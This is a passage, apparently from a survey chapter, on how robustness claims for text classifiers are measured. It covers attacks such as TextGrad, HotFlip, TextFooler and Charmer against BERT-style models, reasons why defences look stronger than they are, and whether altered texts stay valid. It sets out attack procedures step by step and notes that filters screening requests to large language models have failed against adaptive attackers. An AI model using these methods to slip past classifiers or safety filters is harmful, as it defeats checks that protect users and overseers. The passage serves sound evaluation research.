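The last column gives upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the original figures were too high by at least 50, 32.8 and 37 percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding therefore seems to have made the network less robust, although both accuracies are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove it.

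The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. The variant's designers had claimed only 16% accuracy, because they had already tested it with a strong attack.

### Broken despite adaptive testing

A defence can still fail after its designers test it with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. All nine ICLR papers had already argued that their methods withstood adaptive attacks. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reported ways around thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' designers had tried to use adaptive attacks. It concluded that such evaluations are typically incomplete.

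An attacker who knows how a defence works can still miss its weakness. The designers of random resizing accounted for the randomness when they attacked their own defence, but they optimised against too few random draws. Designers also have less reason to keep improving an attack once it fails, because they hoped it would fail.

### What applies to text

Researchers have also mistaken failed attacks for robustness in text classifiers, but these attacks fail for partly different reasons than attacks on image classifiers. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a pixel well, but it only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a letter or word, even in a classifier with no defence. Many text attacks, including TextFooler and Charmer, only run the classifier and don't use gradients, so a defence that spoils the gradient doesn't stop them. They work less well when edits to the text barely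 change the classifier's scores, as happens in an overconfident network.

Text also has an advantage for the evaluator because B(x) is finite. When the set of edits is small, the evaluator can try every text in B(x) instead of searching it. That isn't possible for images whose pixel values vary over a continuous range.

The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list for a misled attack carry over quite well to text. One is that random sampling finds errors the attack missed. Trying random single typos would quickly have exposed the "sern" error that HotFlip missed in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Another is that the attack does not become more successful when it is allowed larger changes, and HotFlip's success levelled off on Huang and colleagues' word classifiers. A third is that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it, which should not happen because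 an attacker who has the gradient can always ignore it. HotFlip fails this check badly on large language networks, even undefended ones.

### A better search among the same substitutes

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, adapted PGD to text. Their attack, also called TextGrad, doesn't try to move a word gradually towards its substitute. It adjusts probabilities, which can change gradually:

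1. A language model proposes substitutes for each word piece.
2. TextGrad gives every position a probability of being changed and every substitute a probability of being chosen. The position probabilities may add up to at most k, the permitted number of changes.
3. It draws 20 altered texts according to these probabilities, computes a gradient for each, and averages the gradients.
4. It shifts the probabilities in the direction that lowers the margin and adjusts them to satisfy the limits again. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to 20 times.
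5. It draws 20 final texts and returns the most fluent one that the classifier mislabels. If there is none, it starts again from different probabilities, at most ten times.

TextGrad's loss contains a second term for fluency, which favours substitutes to which a language model assigns high probability in context. The attack term uses the margin between the classifier's scores rather than a probability, so progress can still be measured despite the rounding described in the previous section.

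TextGrad draws whole combinations of substitutions, so it can find errors that no single substitution would reveal. In the earlier three-word example, only the version with words 2 and 3 replaced was misclassified. Greedy search never reaches that version, but if each word had a one-half probability of being replaced, 20 draws would include it about 93% of the time.

Hou and colleagues tested several BERT models trained to withstand attacks. They used TextGrad, a greedy search with the same candidate substitutes as TextGrad, and TextFooler, which takes its substitutes from a different source. Each attack could change at most a quarter of the words. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, with the greedy figures calculated from the published success rates. In every row but the first, the training shifts the vectors inside the network instead of editing the texts.

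| Training | Standard | Under TextFooler | Under greedy search | Under TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| PGD | 92.3% | 23.7% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 26.2% | 20.0% | 7.3% |
| InfoBERT | 92.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes almost entirely from the search. The two attacks may not permit exactly the same texts, because TextGrad replaces word pieces and Hou and colleagues describe some extra filters only for TextGrad. But filters can only make TextGrad's task harder, so they can't explain why it found more errors.

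For FreeLB, greedy search overstated robust accuracy by at least 12.7 points, compared with at least 5.3 for normal training. FreeLB's lead over normal training was 8.7 points under greedy search but only 1.3 under TextGrad. FreeLB was also more accurate than PGD training under greedy search but less accurate under TextGrad. The TextGrad results remove most of the evidence that FreeLB helped, but they don't settle which of these models is the most robust, because they too are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

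On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, TextGrad also found more errors than greedy search for all six defences tested, including two that add altered texts to the training data. The published percentages correspond to 162 to 196 attacked examples per model, and TextGrad broke 18 to 27 more of them than greedy search did. Greedy search therefore found at most 80% to 88% of the breakable examples, depending on the defence.

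The difference between the TextFooler and TextGrad columns reflects both a better search and different substitute words. Comparisons with GBDA, an earlier gradient-based attack, have the same problem. Hou and colleagues write that TextGrad had the highest success rate in every setting, but GBDA beat it on two of the six RTE defences, by less than two points each time. GBDA is allowed to change more than a quarter of the words, so it may have succeeded with texts that the other attacks were not allowed to submit.

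It is also doubtful that TextGrad was what broke these defences. TextFooler had already fooled every model in the table on more than 70% of the SST-2 sentences that the model labelled correctly. Even under that attack, none of the four defences did more than about 10 points better than normal training, and ASCC did slightly worse.

ASCC's low scores here are consistent with its exact robust accuracy of 80.8% on IMDB in the enumeration described earlier. That enumeration used an LSTM and allowed at most two substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms, while the attacks here could change a quarter of the words and took their substitutes from other sources.

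### When the attacker may change more words

Hou and colleagues also attacked a normally trained BERT on SST-2, varying the share of words an attack could change. The table's rows show the effect of a larger perturbation set, and its columns show the effect of a better search. The figures are attack success rates on sentences the model labelled correctly.

| Attack | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
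|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 9.3% | 27.5% | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| Greedy search | 18.0% | 49.2% | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 88.7% | 95.8% |

At a limit of 5%, TextGrad breaks 31.6% of the sentences and greedy search breaks 18.0%, so greedy search finds at most 57% of the breakable sentences. At a limit of 30%, it finds at most 94%. TextGrad's success rate triples between the two limits, but this increase doesn't measure how much greedy search overstates robustness, because a higher limit makes the test harder for the classifier.

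So greedy search missed the largest share of errors when the perturbation set was smallest, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that HotFlip overestimated robustness more as the set grew. The two results are compatible, because a search limited to one or two words has no room for a wasted substitution, but an inefficient search can still find an error if it can change a third of the sentence. We don't know how many errors TextGrad itself missed at each limit, so the real shares could follow a different pattern.

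These experiments also show that HotFlip is weak against a large transformer as well as small convolutional networks. On a normally trained RoBERTa-large, HotFlip broke 23.3% of the correctly labelled SST-2 sentences. With candidates generated in the same way, greedy search broke 91.1% and TextGrad 96.5%. HotFlip therefore found at most 24% of the breakable sentences. Greedy search doesn't use the gradient, so its lead over HotFlip is the warning sign mentioned above. Nobody had designed this network to mislead an attack, and the likely cause is that a first-order estimate poorly predicts the effect of replacing a whole word.

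### Training against the stronger attack

Hou and colleagues used TextGrad for adversarial training. They ran it for 5 steps during training and for 20 steps, with up to 10 restarts, during testing. They compared this method with training on texts generated by TextFooler.

| Training | Standard | Under TextGrad | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% |
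| TextFooler texts | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% |
| TextGrad texts | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

Each adversarially trained model scores highest under the attack used in its training. Testing the TextFooler-trained model only with TextFooler would greatly overstate its robustness, since another attack lowers its accuracy from 49.7% to 16.0%.

The TextGrad-trained model has the same weakness. Its accuracy drops from 50.6% to 27.6% under BERT-Attack, which combines greedy search with substitutes from a language model. TextGrad also takes substitutes from a language model, but the two attacks filter them differently. Some of this 23-point drop probably comes from texts that TextGrad's filters exclude, and some may come from errors that training has made harder for TextGrad to find. We can't separate the two causes from these figures. A greedy attack on this model with TextGrad's own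 candidates would give a lower bound on the number of errors TextGrad missed.

TextGrad training still seems useful. It gives the highest accuracy in this comparison under two of the three attacks, and under the third, TextFooler, its accuracy is still 18 points above that of normal training. It also lowers standard accuracy by 12.7 points.

### Typo correctors against Charmer

Pruthi and colleagues wrote that their typo corrector, described earlier, "provides a strong defense", but they had allowed the attacker only one or two edits per text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later trained the strongest version of the corrector, put it in front of BERT, and attacked it on SST-2 with Charmer. They first allowed up to ten edits, under the same strict rules as Charmer's attack on robust encodings.

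Under these rules, Charmer changed the predicted label of 70.3% of the correctly classified sentences, lowering accuracy from 88.5% to about 26%. The corrector still helped, because the same attack lowered the accuracy of undefended BERT to about 3%.

The one-edit accuracy that Pruthi and colleagues published is exact, so no search can lower it. Ten edits allow a much larger set of perturbations, and accuracy could fall steeply for that reason alone. A fall at ten edits therefore doesn't show that the original search missed errors.

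The 68.0% accuracy that Pruthi and colleagues reported under two edits was an upper bound, so their search could have missed errors. Charmer made 2.08 edits on average, apparently counting only the sentences it attacked successfully. Since each of these needed at least one edit, an average of 2.08 means that at least 46% of them needed no more than two. Two edits are therefore enough to bring accuracy down to about 60% or less. But the test sentences and classifiers were different, and the rules for a single edit may have been too, so this is only weak evidence that the original search missed errors.

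Charmer succeeded more often when Abad Rocamora and colleagues relaxed the rules one at a time. Its success rate against the corrector rose from 70.3% to 93.9% when it could change last letters, to 98.6% when it could change first letters, and to 99.2% when it could use characters other than lowercase letters. Allowing edits to short words or several edits per word raised the rate only to about 74%. Without any of these rules, Charmer succeeded on every sentence, as it had against robust encodings.

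As with robust encodings, these higher rates measure how narrow the protected set is, not how good the original search was. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that typo defences give a false impression of robustness, which is fair if a reader takes "robust to typos" to mean any typo. An accurate summary of the corrector would give results both under its own rules and under rules a real attacker might follow.

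The same paper has a cleaner test of the search, comparing Charmer with a fast version that tries new characters at only one position per step instead of 20. Both versions have the same limit on edits. On RTE, the fast version broke 89.6% of the sentence pairs that an ordinary BERT labelled correctly, while the full version broke 97.0%. The fast version therefore found at most 92% of the breakable pairs.

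Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared Charmer with a search that tries every character at every position, using a single edit on SST-2. This exhaustive search finds every sentence that one edit can make an ordinary BERT model misclassify, so the comparison shows how many of them Charmer misses. Charmer's success rate kept growing as it considered more positions, but more slowly beyond 20, so they chose 20.

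Adversarial training with Charmer cut the success rate of one-edit attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, but this improvement was measured with Charmer itself rather than by enumerating every edit. HotFlip's success against networks trained on its own texts shows why it is risky to test a defence with the attack used to train it. An exact check is feasible here. With one-edit sets of the size given earlier for SST-2, checking 1,000 sentences would take less than ten hours at a thousand model runs per second.

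Charmer training also did nothing against word substitution. TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of sentences both before and after it.

### How recent papers report robustness

Of the 2025 papers discussed earlier, those on LipsLev and AdaptDel prove lower bounds on robust accuracy, while those by Bouri and Saoud and by Wang and Lin rely on attacks.

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* proposes a module called PURE, which tries to make a language network harder to attack by changing its last layer. At that layer each word piece has a vector. For each text, PURE finds the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the vectors, called the first principal component, and removes it:

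X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Here the rows of X are the vectors and v₁ is their main direction. If a text has two word pieces with vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), the main direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The paper hypothesises that vectors spread more evenly in all directions leave fewer "weak spots" for an attacker to exploit.

This is a reason to expect some improvement, but it does not limit how far a substitution can move the margin. The method therefore provides no certificate of robustness, and evidence for it has to come from attacks such as TextFooler.

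An adaptive attack could exploit the fact that PURE computes v₁ from the submitted text, which lets the attacker influence what PURE removes. In the example, suppose a substitution changes the second vector to (0, −6). The main direction is now close to (0, 1), so PURE removes most of the second number and keeps most of the first, the reverse of what it did before. TextFooler would use such a substitution only if it happened to lower the correct label's probability by itself. It is unknown whether an attack that searches for these substitutions would find many more errors.

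PURE also estimates the direction with random projections to save time, and its designers suggest that the randomness may weaken attacks. If the projections change between runs, evaluators should fix the projections or average over several draws, as with any other random classifier.

The PURE paper objects that certification involves impractical constraints and can take a long time. Randomized smoothing is slow, but certifying Jia and colleagues' convolutional network was much faster than attacking it. The paper's other objection, that defenders seldom know which substitutes an attacker will use, is stronger. However, it also applies to accuracy measured under attack, which covers only the substitutes that the chosen attack can submit.

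Some of the filters that screen requests to large language models, which are text classifiers too, have likewise failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Are the broken defences a selected sample?

Researchers may choose to attack defences that look easy to break, and an unsuccessful attack gives them less to publish. If so, the published failures overstate how often defences fail.

This objection is weak against the ICLR study. Athalye and colleagues chose the defences by conference, year and type of claim, before anyone knew which would fail, and they reported the two whose claims survived. The claims of the other seven failed, which is a high rate from a small sample. Even if we treat the nine as a random sample of such defences, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 97%. The study also left out defences with proofs, so its failure rate applies only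 to robustness claims based on attacks that had failed.

The objection is stronger against *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which chose its thirteen defences "for illustrative and pedagogical purposes", so the failure of all thirteen doesn't mean that nearly all defences would fail. The failures still show that a designer's own adaptive attack is not enough to establish robustness, however the defences were chosen.

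There is no comparable survey of every text defence from one conference. Hou and colleagues took their defences from software written for an earlier benchmark, which gave them less freedom to pick easy targets. But they were presenting a new attack, TextGrad, and had an interest in its success. They limited query-based attacks to 2,000 queries per text, while TextGrad could compute about 400 gradients per start and restart up to ten times. A higher query limit might have narrowed TextGrad's lead over greedy search, though greedy search usually stops long before 2,000 queries on short texts.

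Selection affects only estimates of how common failure is. A misclassified text from B(x) counts as a failure regardless of why someone looked for it, so FreeLB's accuracy on those SST-2 sentences can't be above 7.3% under the rules TextGrad followed.

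## When attacks break the rules: altered texts that change the meaning

TextFooler altered a film review that praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" so that it described a story "pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But many readers would also call the new sentence negative. If they are right, BERT labeled it correctly, and its measured accuracy under attack was too low.

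Altered texts like this one make accuracy under attack too low, which counteracts the inflation from errors the attack fails to find. If attacks produce enough of these texts, published figures could understate robustness.

### What human raters thought of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving a text's meaning, grammar and the label people give it. Alzantot and colleagues reported that people classified the genetic attack's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested both attacks again. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. Ten people compared each text with its original and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly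 agree).

When people rated whether the altered texts kept the original meaning, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") set by Morris and colleagues. They think earlier studies got better results partly because raters in those studies judged how similar the two texts were. People tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

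LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same greedy search. They used human ratings to set minimum cosine similarities of 0.9 between the vectors of a word and its substitute, and 0.98 between those of the original and altered texts. (They give TextFooler's own minimum for words as 0.5, although the paper that introduced it gives 0.7.) The stricter attack also rejects any substitution that adds an error LanguageTool can detect. The table compares the two versions as attacks on BERT.

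| Dataset | Meaning rating: TextFooler | Stricter version | Attack success: TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The genetic search's success rate fell just as steeply. On MR, it succeeded on 95.0% of the texts under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% under the stricter ones. Most of the drop comes from the limit on word similarity. The stricter greedy attack succeeded on 52.9% of the MR texts when that limit was removed, but on only 11.6% when the grammar check was removed instead.

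Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion again relies on searches failing to find successful attacks. Under the stricter limits, the genetic search broke slightly more MR texts than greedy search did, so greedy search found at most 88% of the texts that could be broken.

The stricter limits also exclude some harmless substitutions. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that people accepted some substitutions with lower similarity scores. The fall from 86.6% to 10.6% therefore doesn't mean that 76 of every 87 successful attacks were invalid.

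### How many of the substitutes are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined individual word substitutions. The PWWS attack takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but it doesn't check which sense the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" has the right sense, while "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend". Of 26,600 substitutions PWWS made in AG-News articles, about 20% were synonyms for the sense used in the text and 75% for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

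The other common sources of substitutes did worse. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the synonym space that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense and 1.01 with a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the same word. Among BERT's top 30 predictions for the gap left by a removed word, an average of only 0.08 were synonyms with the right sense, and 0.06 were antonyms.

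The filters that attacks use don't reliably remove bad substitutes:

- Word similarity separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but barely separates right senses from wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.63.
- A common sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector, gave about the same similarity to the original whether Chiang and Lee inserted synonyms or antonyms.
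- When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors.

The last result also affects Morris and colleagues' stricter attack. Different forms of a word have very similar vectors, so a high similarity threshold favours them, and LanguageTool often misses the resulting mistakes. In one success, the attack changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". The new sentence is clumsy but still negative, so BERT makes a real error when it labels it positive.

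Chiang and Lee's test is strict, because a word can be a reasonable substitute without appearing in WordNet's list. The test also relies on an automatic tool to decide which sense each word has, so the tool's mistakes affect the counts. In addition, a substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. For example, the genetic attack of Singh and colleagues replaced "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item. The two words name different bodies, but the item still belongs to the same topic.

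### Changed meaning and changed labels

Robust accuracy depends on whether the label is still correct after the text is altered, which people can judge directly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were originals, and others had been altered by one of nine word-level attacks. People gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews.

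The share of altered reviews that kept their original label was 85.9% for TextFooler, 74.8% for PWWS and 55.4% for BAE, which is little better than guessing between two labels. Although most of TextFooler's reviews kept their label, people still saw a change in meaning, and their ratings of how well its texts preserved the original meaning averaged only 2.47 out of 4.

Hauser and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They had people rate single substitutions, each shown with a few surrounding words, and called an altered text valid only if every substitution in it preserved the meaning. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) the share of attacked texts with i changed words, they estimate

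share of valid texts ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Each word change made by TextFooler had a 24% chance of being valid, so a text with two changes had about a 6% chance, and one with three about 1.4%. Averaged over the actual number of changes in each text, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1% of BAE's.

The formula treats substitutions as independent. If acceptable substitutions tend to occur in the same texts, more texts are valid than it predicts. In the extreme case, where a text's substitutions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, roughly a quarter of TextFooler's texts would be valid. Hauser and colleagues think even 4% is too high, because people probably judge a text with several changes more harshly.

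The choice of standard matters enormously. In TextFooler's original test on MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack broke 74.5% of the texts. If only a share v of these were valid, accuracy under valid attacks was

86.0 − 74.5 · v

With v = 0.859, based on the labels people gave, accuracy under valid attacks is 22%. With v = 0.04, based on the estimate of preserved meaning, it is 83%. These figures are only illustrations, because both values of v come from other classifiers and datasets. For a sentiment classifier, people's labels are the relevant standard, because a review that is clumsy or slightly different in meaning still has a correct label. By that standard, TextFooler's figure understates accuracy under valid attacks by about 10 points, and BERT is still far from robust.

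An attacker may have to meet other standards. Morris and colleagues point out that someone submitting a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, but people downloading an illegal PDF don't mind if it has obviously been altered. When a message must pass as genuine, it matters whether readers suspect that it was altered. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

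### Recent checks

Newer attacks can still change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports success rates above 99%. But when raters in a 2024 competition read a sample of the attack's texts, they judged that only 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the context, and it can also delete words. All the rated texts came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% targeted a classifier with adversarial training, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

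In fact-checking, a small change of meaning can change the correct label. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 400 false claims so that an automatic fact-checker would no longer reject them. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. Mistral-7B corrected the year to 2007, the fact-checker stopped rejecting the claim, and the usual success rate counted this as a successful attack.

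Cen and colleagues counted a rewrite as valid only if the original false claim could still be recovered from it. When Mistral-7B removed or weakened details, its rewrites fooled one fact-checker on 78.4% of 375 claims, but only one claim (0.27%) had a valid rewrite that fooled it. Filtering by sentence similarity hardly helped. When GPT-4.1 rewrote claims in the same way, the filter lowered the success rate from 41.1% to 40.3%, while the success rate counting only valid rewrites was 2.1%.

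Counting invalid texts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. When the two models rewrote claims to make them more complex, Mistral-7B fooled a BERT fact-checker more often than GPT-4.1 did (90.0% against 57.1%). When only valid rewrites were counted, GPT-4.1 had the higher rate, at 51.7% against 15.1%.

An automatic check determined which rewrites were valid. Two experts also labelled a sample of 400 rewrites, including some that hadn't fooled a fact-checker, and the check's results matched theirs on 87.5%. The published precision and recall imply that the experts accepted 180 and the check accepted 210, so the check accepted somewhat too many on this sample.

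Human checks are still not routine. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text, relies on a similarity threshold and has no human ratings of whether the original labels still apply. *LBA* (2026) uses both human evaluators and GPT-4o to assess altered texts, but the altered wording might mislead a language model judge as well as the classifier.

### How invalid texts change the four figures

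The objection is that B(x) may be the wrong set. The upper bound still holds, because its proof does not depend on what the texts mean.

Let V(x) contain only the members of B(x) for which the original label is still correct. It includes x itself. Then

certified accuracy over B(x) ≤ exact accuracy over B(x) ≤ exact accuracy over V(x) ≤ accuracy under valid attacks

where the last figure counts a text as broken only if the attack returned a valid version. The second inequality holds because V(x) is part of B(x), and the third because every valid success is a misclassified member of V(x). Ordinary attack accuracy, which also counts invalid successes, can be above or below exact accuracy over V(x).

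Suppose a classifier labels 18 of 20 unaltered texts correctly, and an attack breaks ten of them. Enumeration shows that three more can be broken, and a proof shows that four of the remaining five cannot. People then read the misclassified versions. For two of the ten texts that the attack broke, the version it returned is invalid, and no valid version is misclassified. Of the three texts that the attack missed, only one has a valid misclassified version.

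| | All of B(x) | Valid versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Attack accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 25% | 45% |
| Certified accuracy | 20% | at least 20% |
| Gap | 15 points | 5 points |
| Share found | 10/13 = 77% | 8/9 = 89% |

The published attack accuracy of 40% understates robustness here, since the relevant figure is 45%. The exact figure of 25% is 20 points too low. Enumeration finds every error in B(x), including the false ones, so an overly broad set distorts the result more when the search is more thorough. If all 13 breakable texts had valid misclassified versions, the exact figure would be 25% in both columns, and the published 40% would be 15 points too high.

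Certified accuracy has the same weakness. A proof must cover every member of B(x), so a single invalid version labeled differently from the original prevents certification. The figure is still a safe lower bound over V(x), but it may be unnecessarily low. Even a perfect classifier would fail on the review at the start of this section, because it would correctly label the "pompous" version negative. Training a classifier to be robust on B(x) would train it to ignore the difference between "powerful" and "pompous".

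The exact figures from earlier sections therefore apply to their perturbation sets as defined. Some of the missed errors are clearly real, such as the one caused by the typo "sern" for "seen", but we can't tell from the totals how many of the others are.

Checking an attack's successes is cheap. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement, so ten judgements on each of 100 texts cost $60. Correcting an exact robustness figure takes much more reading, because a single text may have thousands of misclassified versions, and any of them could be valid.

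### Accidental typos and repeated attempts

Even if every member of B(x) is valid, the worst one may never occur by accident. If the classifier mislabels only one of a sentence's millions of versions, a careless typist will almost never produce it. When typos are accidental, average-case accuracy is more useful:

average-case accuracy = (1/n) Σ P[f(zᵢ) = yᵢ]

where zᵢ is a version of text i with the typos that ordinary users make. If these typos stay within B(x), average-case accuracy is at least as high as exact robust accuracy, because a text without any misclassified version contributes a probability of 1. High robust accuracy therefore guarantees good performance on ordinary typos, but low robust accuracy doesn't imply poor performance. Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained film-review network had an exact robust accuracy of 25.8%, yet its accuracy on accidental typos could be close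 to its standard accuracy of 79.0%.

The worst case matters when someone can keep trying. Suppose the classifier mislabels one in every 1,000 versions of a spam message. Its average-case accuracy on that message is 99.9%, but a spammer who tries versions at random and can see which ones get through succeeds within 1,000 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 3,000 attempts, the probability is 95%. The spammer can then send the successful version to everyone whose mail passes through the same filter.

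A guided search needs far fewer attempts. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler used an average of 77 queries per MR review under its original limits. People needed even fewer in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), where participants changed words in film reviews under strict instructions to keep the texts valid. They fooled the classifier in about half the cases, with an average of 10.9 queries.

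Limiting the number of attempts helps only if the limit is hard to avoid. If the filter blocks an account after ten attempts, the spammer who guesses at random has about a 1% chance per account. With 100 accounts, the chance is back to 63%.
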